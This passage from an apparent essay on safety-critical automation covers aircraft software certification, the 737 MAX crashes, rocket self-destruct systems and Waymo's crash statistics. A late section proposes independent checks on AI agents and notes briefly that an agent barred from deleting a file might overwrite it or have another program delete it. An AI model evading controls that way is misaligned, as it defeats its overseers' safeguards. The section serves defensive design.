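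The FAA also forbids designs in which a single failure leads to a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. Designers therefore combine independent safeguards and multiply their failure rates together, as Sandia's engineers did. If a backup is broken without anyone noticing 0.1% of the time, and the main device fails once in a million hours, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours.

### Why testing cannot confirm it

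A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that an aircraft model meets this standard. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft in airline service would take about 900 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers can often shorten hardware tests by testing parts separately or overloading them until they break. Software has no comparable breaking point and does not wear out. Its faults are design mistakes, present from the start, that appear only when a particular input arrives. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined possible ways to shorten the tests.

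Running many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten the wait for a failure enough. If the system is allowed to fail once in a billion 10-hour flights, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

Testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common bugs tend to appear early, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a command and control system, where the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th.

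A long run without failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the testers know nothing else about it, it has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For even odds on a billion hours, they would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who claims more after a shorter test needs to have had good reasons to trust the program before the test.

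One form of redundancy is to have three teams write the same program separately and have the aircraft follow the majority. How much this reduces failures depends on whether the versions fail independently. If they do, and each fails on one input in a million, two versions will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If they don't, the majority could be wrong as often as once in 100 hours.

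Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so teams working separately still make mistakes in the same places. A test of realistic length also cannot show that a particular set of versions is free of this problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failures, even though their true rate was hundreds of times higher than independence implied.

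Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more operation than in 1993. That leaves doubts about the simulator and about whether the program that marks the answers right or wrong is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that others attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence its designers made it possible to collect.

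### What regulators accept for software

The limit of one in a billion does not cover software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. The FAA accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, so it asks for "development assurance", meaning evidence that the manufacturer specified, built and checked the system with rigor that matches the harm a fault could do.

The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels, from A (could contribute to a catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D 26 and level E none. Developers have to link the code to written requirements, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must check much of the work.

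Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. A tester who tries both conditions true and then both false will see both outcomes, but won't detect an error if the program never checks whether the wheels are turning. The tester therefore has to make each condition false while the other stays true.

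None of this produces an error rate. If a development method has succeeded 10 times out of 10, and nobody knows anything else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. They criticized DO-178B, the previous edition, because regulators demanded a tiny failure probability, could not prove that anyone had achieved it, and settled for a method that was not sufficient either. Defenders of the standard replied that if nobody can demonstrate one in a billion, regulators are right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the two sides can only settle which practices work better by comparing how often each lets a dangerous fault through. They complain that the industry has hardly collected such data in 20 years. Nobody even records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns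 out to be false.

The best argument for the existing method is its service history. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under them have turned out acceptably safe. But that is evidence about the method as a whole, including pilots who rescue aircraft from faults the analysis missed. It is much weaker evidence about a new function whose designers have misjudged its danger.

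### The 737 MAX

A manufacturer's safety analysis may count on pilots to respond to failures. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. If pilots can recognize a failure and responding would not overload them, the analyst may assume they will respond successfully. In the formula for the delegation threshold, this amounts to setting the catch rate h to 100%.

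Boeing relied on such an assumption for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added an automatic trim system called MCAS. When a sensor on the nose showed the aircraft at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

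According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". A major failure is allowed once in 100,000 flight hours and is exempt from the ban on single failures, so Boeing could rely on one sensor.

The classification depended on the pilots acting quickly and correctly. Boeing expected them to pull the nose up, trim against the movement and, if it persisted, cut the power to the trim motor. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report found that the usual assumption was a response within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. The safety board found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never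 faced the false stall warning and conflicting speed readings that came with a real failure. Airline pilots were even less prepared because their manuals did not explain the system.

On October 28, 2018, a badly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, eventually cut the power to the trim motor and landed. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain countered the system more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

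The FAA then estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight just after take-off. The crew cut the power to the trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back with the hand wheel. The power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

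If a potentially fatal fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, pilots must prevent a crash in 9,999 of every 10,000 cases to limit crashes to one in a billion hours. In three cases in service, they prevented one crash. Three cases are too few to establish how often pilots succeed, but if they failed only once in 10,000 cases, the chance of two or more crashes in three cases would have been about 3 in 100 million.

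The mistake was in the hazard classification, which determined how much redundancy the system needed and how closely anyone examined it. The software did what its specification required, so more rigorous programming would not have prevented the crashes.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. The FAA let it return in November 2020, after Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited it to one nose-down push that pilots can always overcome. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. Congress ordered the FAA to have manufacturers document how fast they expect pilots to respond. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognize a warning and consider what happens if nobody acts on it. Analysts may still treat a reasonable crew action as certain to succeed.

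### Automatic landing

Airlines have let machines land passenger aircraft in fog for decades. A British Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in 1965. British regulators asked for no more than one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings, about a tenth of the rate for manual landings. Aircraft that land in the thickest fog carry enough duplicate equipment to complete the landing after one part fails. The pilots supervise and can abort the landing by climbing away, but they may see too little to land by hand.

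An automated system in a small aircraft may have no capable human to supervise it. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified on a Piper M600 in 2020, is designed to land the plane if the pilot collapses. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can activate by itself. Autoland then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. In December 2025, it landed a King Air with two pilots aboard near Denver after the plane lost cabin pressure. Garmin called this the system's first complete use in a real emergency. The operator said both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system in control.

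An emergency landing system of this kind does not need to be as reliable as a healthy pilot. If everyone aboard would otherwise almost certainly die, even a system that failed one time in ten would be well worth using. If it activates when it isn't needed, a healthy pilot can cancel it.

### Flying with fewer pilots

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. Manufacturers would like one to fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (June 2025) reported the conclusion that equal safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. The open problems were fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss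 of cross-checks between pilots, toilet breaks, and how to detect that the lone pilot is incapacitated.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the simulator experiments behind the finding. One pilot would be away for 120 to 150 minutes, whereas cockpit naps today are limited to 45. When a problem cut the rest short, crews had trouble working as a team again, partly because the pilot who had been asleep did not know what had happened. Most participants in one experiment found it hard to stick to the recovery period after waking, and some called a fixed period unrealistic, especially for a captain. The experiments found no effect of grogginess on performance, but earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes, so a pilot who has just woken may be little help in a five-minute emergency.

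IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, cites the finding as support for its view that automation cannot replace the second pilot. EASA's conclusion is narrower. Some of the uncertainty comes from missing information, because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would help a crew hand over control. EASA also leaves open a later move to fewer pilots if a "smart cockpit", which would monitor pilots better and reduce their workload, first proves useful with two pilots aboard. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already postponed its decision from 2027.

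Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since pilots could lose jobs and manufacturers could sell a cheaper way to fly. The harder problem is the standard "as safe as two pilots." If regulators cannot put a number on pilots' errors, they have no measured rate for a new arrangement to match, even though the standard sounds modest next to one in a billion.

### Machine learning

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed rules for artificial intelligence in aviation and invited comments until February 2026. The rules cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later.

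DO-178C fits neural networks badly because training sets their internal values, so an inspector cannot trace each value to a written requirement. EASA's alternative, "learning assurance", shifts much of the scrutiny to the data. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data represent them.

Careful data collection does not remove the statistical limit. Suppose a network that recognizes runways makes no mistakes on a million independent test images. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be 3 in a million images. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so at that rate the network would make about one error every nine hours. The danger of these errors depends on what else checks the image before the aircraft acts on it.

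## Rockets that destroy themselves without a human command

Most large rockets carry explosives that can destroy them in flight. If a rocket veers towards a town, its flight termination system tears open the fuel tanks so that the rocket loses thrust and its debris falls somewhere less populated. This destroys an expensive rocket and its cargo, but letting it fly on can be worse. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket drifted off course and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggested hundreds, according to O’Callaghan in the magazine *Aerospace America*.

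For decades a person decided when to fire the explosives that destroy a rocket in flight. Since 2017 SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown with an onboard computer that can fire them without anyone's approval at the time. European regulators still require two pilots in an airliner that mostly flies itself, but US launch officials removed the human from a far more drastic decision, partly on safety grounds.

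### The safety officer

Phipps's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system’s integration* describes the older practice at US launch sites. A Mission Flight Control Officer watched tracking data on a display and compared the rocket's path with the planned trajectory and the zones it had to avoid. If the rocket broke the rules, the officer sent a command to arm and fire the charges.

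An officer could fail to destroy a dangerous rocket or destroy a harmless one, and O'Callaghan's list of notable incidents includes an example of each. The Long March had a destruct system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, says China decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. In May 2017 a safety officer in New Zealand destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket after losing contact with it. The company traced the lost signal to a programming error in ground equipment, so the rocket was probably healthy. In 1998 an officer correctly destroyed a Titan IV about five seconds after a short circuit disabled its guidance computer. We can't calculate an error rate from a list that includes only notable incidents.

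### Why the officer was removed

A human typically takes three to five seconds to decide, Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan, whereas an onboard system takes milliseconds. A rocket moving at 2 kilometers per second covers 6 to 10 kilometers while the officer decides. The rules for a human officer therefore have to leave a wider margin around populated areas, so a rocket that has strayed only slightly is more likely to break them.

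The officer also depended on ground equipment, which cannot track a rocket beyond the horizon. An onboard system can keep working there, so rockets can fly routes that ground stations cover poorly, such as south from Cape Canaveral.

The other reasons were cost and pace. Preparing the ground equipment for a different rocket often took 72 hours, according to Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel. Herman writes in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* that the Air Force had aging equipment and fewer staff but was planning for 48 launches a year from Florida by 2020. Companies also wanted to land several boosters at once, and the onboard system could handle several objects in flight. Herman wrote for the Air Force's public affairs office and gives savings at least as much space as safety, so it would be wrong to conclude that officials removed the human only because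 the machine was better at the job.

SpaceX first flew versions of the system that had no control over the explosives. The system's first operational flight was a cargo mission to the International Space Station on February 19, 2017. The 45th Space Wing's *45th SW supports SpaceX’s CRS-10 launch* calls it the first on either of the Air Force's two launch ranges. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the wing and approved the change, remembered the flight as "very tense". It went smoothly, but it showed only that the system did not destroy a healthy rocket. Even after 100 such flights, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, and the flights would provide almost no evidence about how the system handles a rocket that is out of control.

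### How the onboard system works

Before launch, analysts work out flight safety limits, which are the positions, speeds and other conditions beyond which the rocket must not continue. They calculate where debris would fall if the rocket broke up at each point and allow for the delay before the system acts. Engineers load these limits into the onboard units as a data file for that mission.

During the flight, the system gets the rocket's position from GPS satellites and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Inertial sensors still work if the receiver loses the satellite signal, but their errors build up over time. Software compares the results with the limits and, if the rocket has crossed one, recommends destruction to the unit that controls the charges.

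The system has redundant processors, so its designers have to choose what happens when they disagree. Suppose each processor misses 1 dangerous rocket in 1,000 and wrongly condemns 1 healthy rocket in 1,000, and that they err independently:

| Condition for firing the charges | Dangerous rocket not destroyed | Healthy rocket destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| One processor, acting alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
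| Either of two processors | 1 in 1 million | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two processors | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| At least two of three | about 3 in 1 million | about 3 in 1 million |

A vote among three processors reduces both kinds of error, but it does not help if all three have the same faulty software or the same wrong limits.

US regulations also require the system to abort the flight if tracking data is invalid and the rocket could break a limit by flying on. The system must also abort when the rocket approaches conditions that could disable the destruct system, because if it waited until it was certain, it might no longer be able to act.

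### Judgment before the launch

People still decide what counts as too dangerous, but they now do so before the flight. Howard Schindzielorz, the wing's chief engineer, told Herman that his staff still wrote the mission rules and that the change "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process." Safety staff prepared the data for each trial flight and studied the results. They used this experience to develop a standard set of rules for Falcon 9, which officials approved.

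This is a fairly pure example of an advance rule. People have weeks rather than seconds to write it, and others can check their work. Under current regulations, nobody may approve their own work on safety software, and a team independent of the developers must test the most critical parts. After each flight, the operator must compare the data with its assumptions and resolve any inconsistency before flying again.

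The drawback is that nobody can make an exception for an unforeseen case. Sometimes that is an advantage. If Eleazer is right about the Long March, an advance rule would have prevented officials from putting buildings ahead of villagers at the last moment. But there can be good reasons not to destroy a rocket, for instance if its debris would endanger more people than the intact rocket would. The regulations therefore require operators to design the limits so that an abort does not increase the overall risk to the public.

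### The limits for a launch

The FAA (2026) has licensed all US commercial launches under a single set of rules, Part 450, since March 2026. According to eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the online text of the regulations, an operator may launch only if the risk stays within these limits:

| Who is at risk | Measure | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 1 in 10,000 |
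| Workers at neighboring launch operations, as a group | Expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1 million |
| Any one neighboring worker | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in 1 million |

A casualty is a death or serious injury. The first limit excludes people in aircraft and the neighboring workers, who have their own limits. Expected casualties are the average number of casualties if the launch were repeated many times, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty counts the same as a 1 in 1 million chance of 100 casualties.

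Part 450 adds a separate test for disasters that are unlikely but severe. For each foreseeable failure, the operator estimates how many casualties it would cause on average if it happened. If the average is at most 0.001, no destruct system is necessary for this purpose. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the operator can use what the Federal Register (2025) calls a "reduced reliability" system. Above 0.01, the system must have a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. An operator can also avoid needing a destruct system by convincing the FAA that the rocket's record is good enough.

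A limit of one failure in 1,000 uses is much looser than one in a billion flight hours, but the destruct system matters only when the rocket has already gone wrong. Suppose a rocket goes dangerously off course once in 20 flights and its destruct system fails once in 1,000 uses. Both happen together once in 20,000 flights. If debris from successful destructions harms nobody, the launch meets the public limit as long as a double failure would cause no more than two casualties on average. For a new rocket that goes off course every other flight, the average must be no more than 0.2, so the operator needs a better destruct system or a route over fewer people.

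The limits apply to each launch, so the total risk can rise with the number of launches. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. If each were exactly at the public limit, together they would cause an average of one casualty a year.

### Evidence instead of 3,000 tests

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Florida's launch range had supported just over 3,500 launches by the time the Air Force introduced the onboard system, and few of those would have tested a destruct system, because most rockets stay on course. Each ground test uses up explosives and, if it is realistic, a set of rocket tanks.

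The FAA instead accepts a "design reliability" that the operator supports with analysis and fewer tests. An earlier version of the requirement, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), called this "predicted reliability". It required engineers to build a statistical model of the system and to look for sneak circuits (unintended paths for current) and any single part whose failure would disable the system. Under today's rules, the operator also submits plans for testing the design, each finished unit and the installed system before flight, and must monitor the flight conditions that the parts experience.

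In theory, redundancy makes the limit of one failure in 1,000 uses easier to meet, as it does for nuclear weapons. Two independent sets of equipment that each fail 3% of the time meet it together, and showing a 3% failure rate takes only about 100 runs without a failure for each set. But a shared cause that disabled both sets once in 1,000 uses would reach the limit by itself.

### Starship, April 2023

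On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time, from the coast of Texas. The rocket lost its steering after 85 seconds and later began to tumble. The onboard system issued a destruct command, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 more seconds. (Foust's *Starship after the dust settles* attributes the command to human controllers, but the FAA and SpaceX both say the system issued it automatically.) That delay was roughly ten times as long as the few seconds saved by replacing a human officer with an automatic system.

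SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* (2023) reports that SpaceX first told the FAA that the system had "activated as intended". This was true in a narrow sense, since SpaceX later said that all the detonators had fired as expected, but the explosion did not break up the rocket. Nine days later Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, called the delay "way too long", according to the Texas news site MyRGV (2023). He said the rocket needed a longer detonation cord and that thicker air lower down had probably helped to destroy it.

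SpaceX has not published a full explanation, but the most likely one is that the charges were too weak for such a large rocket. In that case the software made the right decision and every component worked, but the design was inadequate. A reliability model that multiplies component failure rates would not account for such a mistake, and a third processor or a second detonator of the same size might not have helped. Part 450 requires operators to allow for the delay before a destruct system activates, but most of Starship's delay came after activation.

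Donald Edberg, an engineering professor, told O'Callaghan that people might have died if the rocket had not been over the ocean. Its position was only partly luck, because operators have to assume the destruct system may fail when they calculate the public risk, which favors routes over water.

SpaceX investigated its own accident under FAA supervision, with NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board as observers. In September the FAA (2023) accepted the company's report, which listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the destruct system. The license covered only one launch, so to fly again SpaceX had to get it modified and show that it had carried out the actions that affected public safety. OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023) reports that SpaceX fitted larger charges. On the second flight, in November, the system fired again, and this time it seems to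 have worked properly.

Even a destruct system that works leaves debris. ProPublica found that after Starship explosions in 2025, air traffic controllers had to clear airspace with little or no warning, and one airliner with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel. The FAA still let SpaceX fly more prototypes through the same airspace.

In November 2026 the FAA proposed to clarify when operators must abort a flight and to let them switch the abort system off and on again during certain phases. The law firm Wiley, in *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), links the changes to a White House goal of 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. Switching the system off can be reasonable when destruction would no longer reduce the risk, since a false alarm could then only do harm. But someone can leave a switch in the wrong position, as Sandia's engineers found with the arming switches on nuclear bombers.

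### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent is most like the rocket's guidance computer, which does the complicated work of flying. The destruct system is like a separate, simpler program that stops the agent when the agent breaks a rule. For example, a company could let a coding agent delete only files that it created during the current task, and only if a backup from the past day exists. The separate program would check both conditions itself instead of relying on the agent's report, and would block the deletion if it could not confirm the backup. These rules can be stricter than a rocket's because blocking a deletion usually does little harm and is easy to reverse, unlike blowing up a rocket.

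Three features of the rocket case are harder to reproduce for AI agents. First, the destruct system makes only one decision, whereas an agent may have hundreds of commands available. Second, the system works from position and speed, which sensors can measure. A program can check whether a backup exists, but not whether a customer would have wanted a particular email sent. Third, the rules remain valid during the flight because the laws of motion and the map do not change. A rocket cannot reach a town without crossing the boundary around it, while an agent that may not delete a file might overwrite it or change a setting so that another program deletes it.

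Another difference is that safety staff load a new set of limits for each launch, which is feasible at one or two launches a week. A company whose agents carry out thousands of tasks a day has to write general rules, which will be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others.

Testing, however, should be easier for agents than for rockets. A company can run the checking program alongside its human reviewers for a while without giving it the power to act, as SpaceX did on its early flights. It can also give the program 3,000 dangerous commands on a disposable copy of a database, while no rocket company could afford to run that many tests with rockets. The result would apply only to the kinds of danger the testers had thought to include.

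## Driverless cars and the risk the public accepts

A rocket's destruct system has one decision to make and on most flights never has to act, whereas a driverless car brakes, turns and changes lanes thousands of times a day among people who never agreed to share the road with it. Nobody could approve each maneuver without in effect driving the car. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, a car can contact a remote worker when a situation is confusing, but the worker only supplies information, and the car continues to drive itself.

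Companies use human supervision when they test new cars, but it is unreliable. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road.

Regulators still have to decide what crash rate they will accept from driverless cars. Unlike the designers of nuclear weapons, they have a long record of how well people do the same job. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that US road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

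### The careful driver and the average driver

A driverless car could be held to the standard of the average driver, of a careful and competent driver, or of something several times safer than either. The average is the easiest to beat because it includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Parliament must approve the principles before the government can authorize any vehicle. This part of the act was still not in force in August 2026. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the UK Government expects the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027.

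The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out draft principles. The act would allow a higher standard, but the draft would require cars only to be as safe as a careful driver. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that a planned United Nations regulation uses the same one, and that a stricter one would delay cars that could save lives. When an earlier government proposed the careful-driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

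The ten draft principles require a car to obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and so on, but none contains a number. The government considered a numerical target and rejected it, partly because small British trials cannot supply enough data and partly because police records are unreliable in some regions. Collision figures also become available too late, after the government has authorized the car.

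Examiners will therefore judge how a car behaves. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training program for examiners. The British government assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. A driving test works for people partly because anyone who can anticipate a cyclist's next move also knows not to drive on with a person under the car, so examiners needn't test for it. A machine could pass the same test without having learned this. In 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise drove on with a person underneath.

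Meeting the act's second aim depends on how much the cars drive as well as how safe they are. A car with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile reduces total injury crashes unless it drives more than about five and a half miles for each human-driven mile it replaces. But a trip that someone would otherwise have made by train, or not at all, replaces no human driving and adds a little risk. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. No single figure can be right, because the effect on crashes depends on which trips the cars replace.

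### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, of the US research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If a car is exactly as deadly as average human driving, the chance of a death in any given mile is 0.0000000109. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than people takes this many miles without a death:

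3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when testing components, which would shorten the distance to 64 million miles. But driverless cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass the test half the time.

Stricter standards need longer tests:

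| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as average US driving | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Twice as safe | 0.55 | 550 million |
| Five times as safe | 0.22 | 1.4 billion |
| A hundred times as safe | 0.01 | 28 billion |

The careful driver's place in this table is uncertain, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. These groups overlap, and some of the crashes would have happened anyway. If a careful driver avoided about half of all deaths, the British standard would match the second row.

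A large fleet will probably be involved in a fatal crash before then, even if somebody else causes it. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer than people. Cars that really are 20% safer would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Cars that are 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

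The distance is much shorter if the cars are much safer. A test that allows up to two deaths in 580 million miles would pass cars that match human drivers' death rate only 5% of the time. It would pass cars with a true death rate 80% lower about 87% of the time. Reductions in injuries are easier to test because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet could demonstrate a 20% reduction in injuries in 161 million miles.

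Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the safety of driverless cars by test-driving them before release. Some of the evidence must come from other sources, such as simulation, and some can come only from use, as with aircraft software. Their calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, concedes that this is normally false but defends such calculations as a way to expose exaggerated claims. It favors estimating how much the miles add to the confidence that engineers had before the car went on the road. This approach is more realistic, although the prior confidence usually comes from the company that wants to sell the car.

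### Waymo's record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. They drove most of those miles after the company opened its taxis to the public, so passengers and pedestrians were exposed to the risk while the company was still gathering evidence.

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, based on 56.7 million miles. The company has since updated the figures itself with the same method. The following table sets the peer-reviewed results, as *Automated vehicles* summarizes them, beside the company's own:

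| Type of crash | Peer-reviewed, 56.7 million miles | Company figures, 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The company's figures also show 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated. They include every crash, regardless of fault. Waymo takes its own crash counts from reports it must file with federal regulators, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

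A common mistake in such comparisons is to count crashes for people but crashed cars for the fleet. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows the mileage only of its own car in a collision, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate per driver, which is one in 100 miles. Using one in 200 miles would make a fleet that is exactly as safe as people look twice as dangerous.

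Human drivers do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figure upward on the estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars had only 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a large improvement.

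Some of the benefit might come from driving newer cars. To allow for this, a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do. The evidence doesn't yet cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, or heavy snow, which is rare in its current cities. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note the cars rely on roads Waymo has mapped beforehand. The figures combine many versions of the software, so a dangerous update could go unnoticed for a while among years of good results. They also compare the cars with average drivers, whereas the standard in British law is a careful driver.

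Waymo's record also does not settle whether its cars reduce deaths. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo includes deaths among serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's driving. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

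Waymo offers a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, instead of a death rate. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation leaves out any crash that only a machine would cause.

Companies that want to hold AI agents to a human standard will have a harder time. Police forces and transport agencies have counted crashes and miles for decades, but few companies know how often their employees delete the wrong database or how many deletions they carry out correctly.

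### Chosen risks and dreaded risks

People may still reject a machine that is safer than they are. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerate. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits, both for activities people choose, such as skiing and flying private planes, and for risks they can hardly avoid, such as those from electric power. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk when they had chosen it.

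Pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose the risk from a driverless taxi. On Starr's reasoning, a car that protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians would be hard to accept even if it reduced deaths overall. The British draft addresses this by stating that cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. But pedestrians have not chosen the risk from human drivers either, so Starr's result doesn't by itself justify a stricter standard for machines.

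Starr's method assumes that society has already struck a good balance between risks and benefits. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, point out that on this assumption a driverless car would be acceptable if it had the same risk as a human driver and greater benefits. But people may tolerate an existing danger only because they don't know about it or have no alternative.

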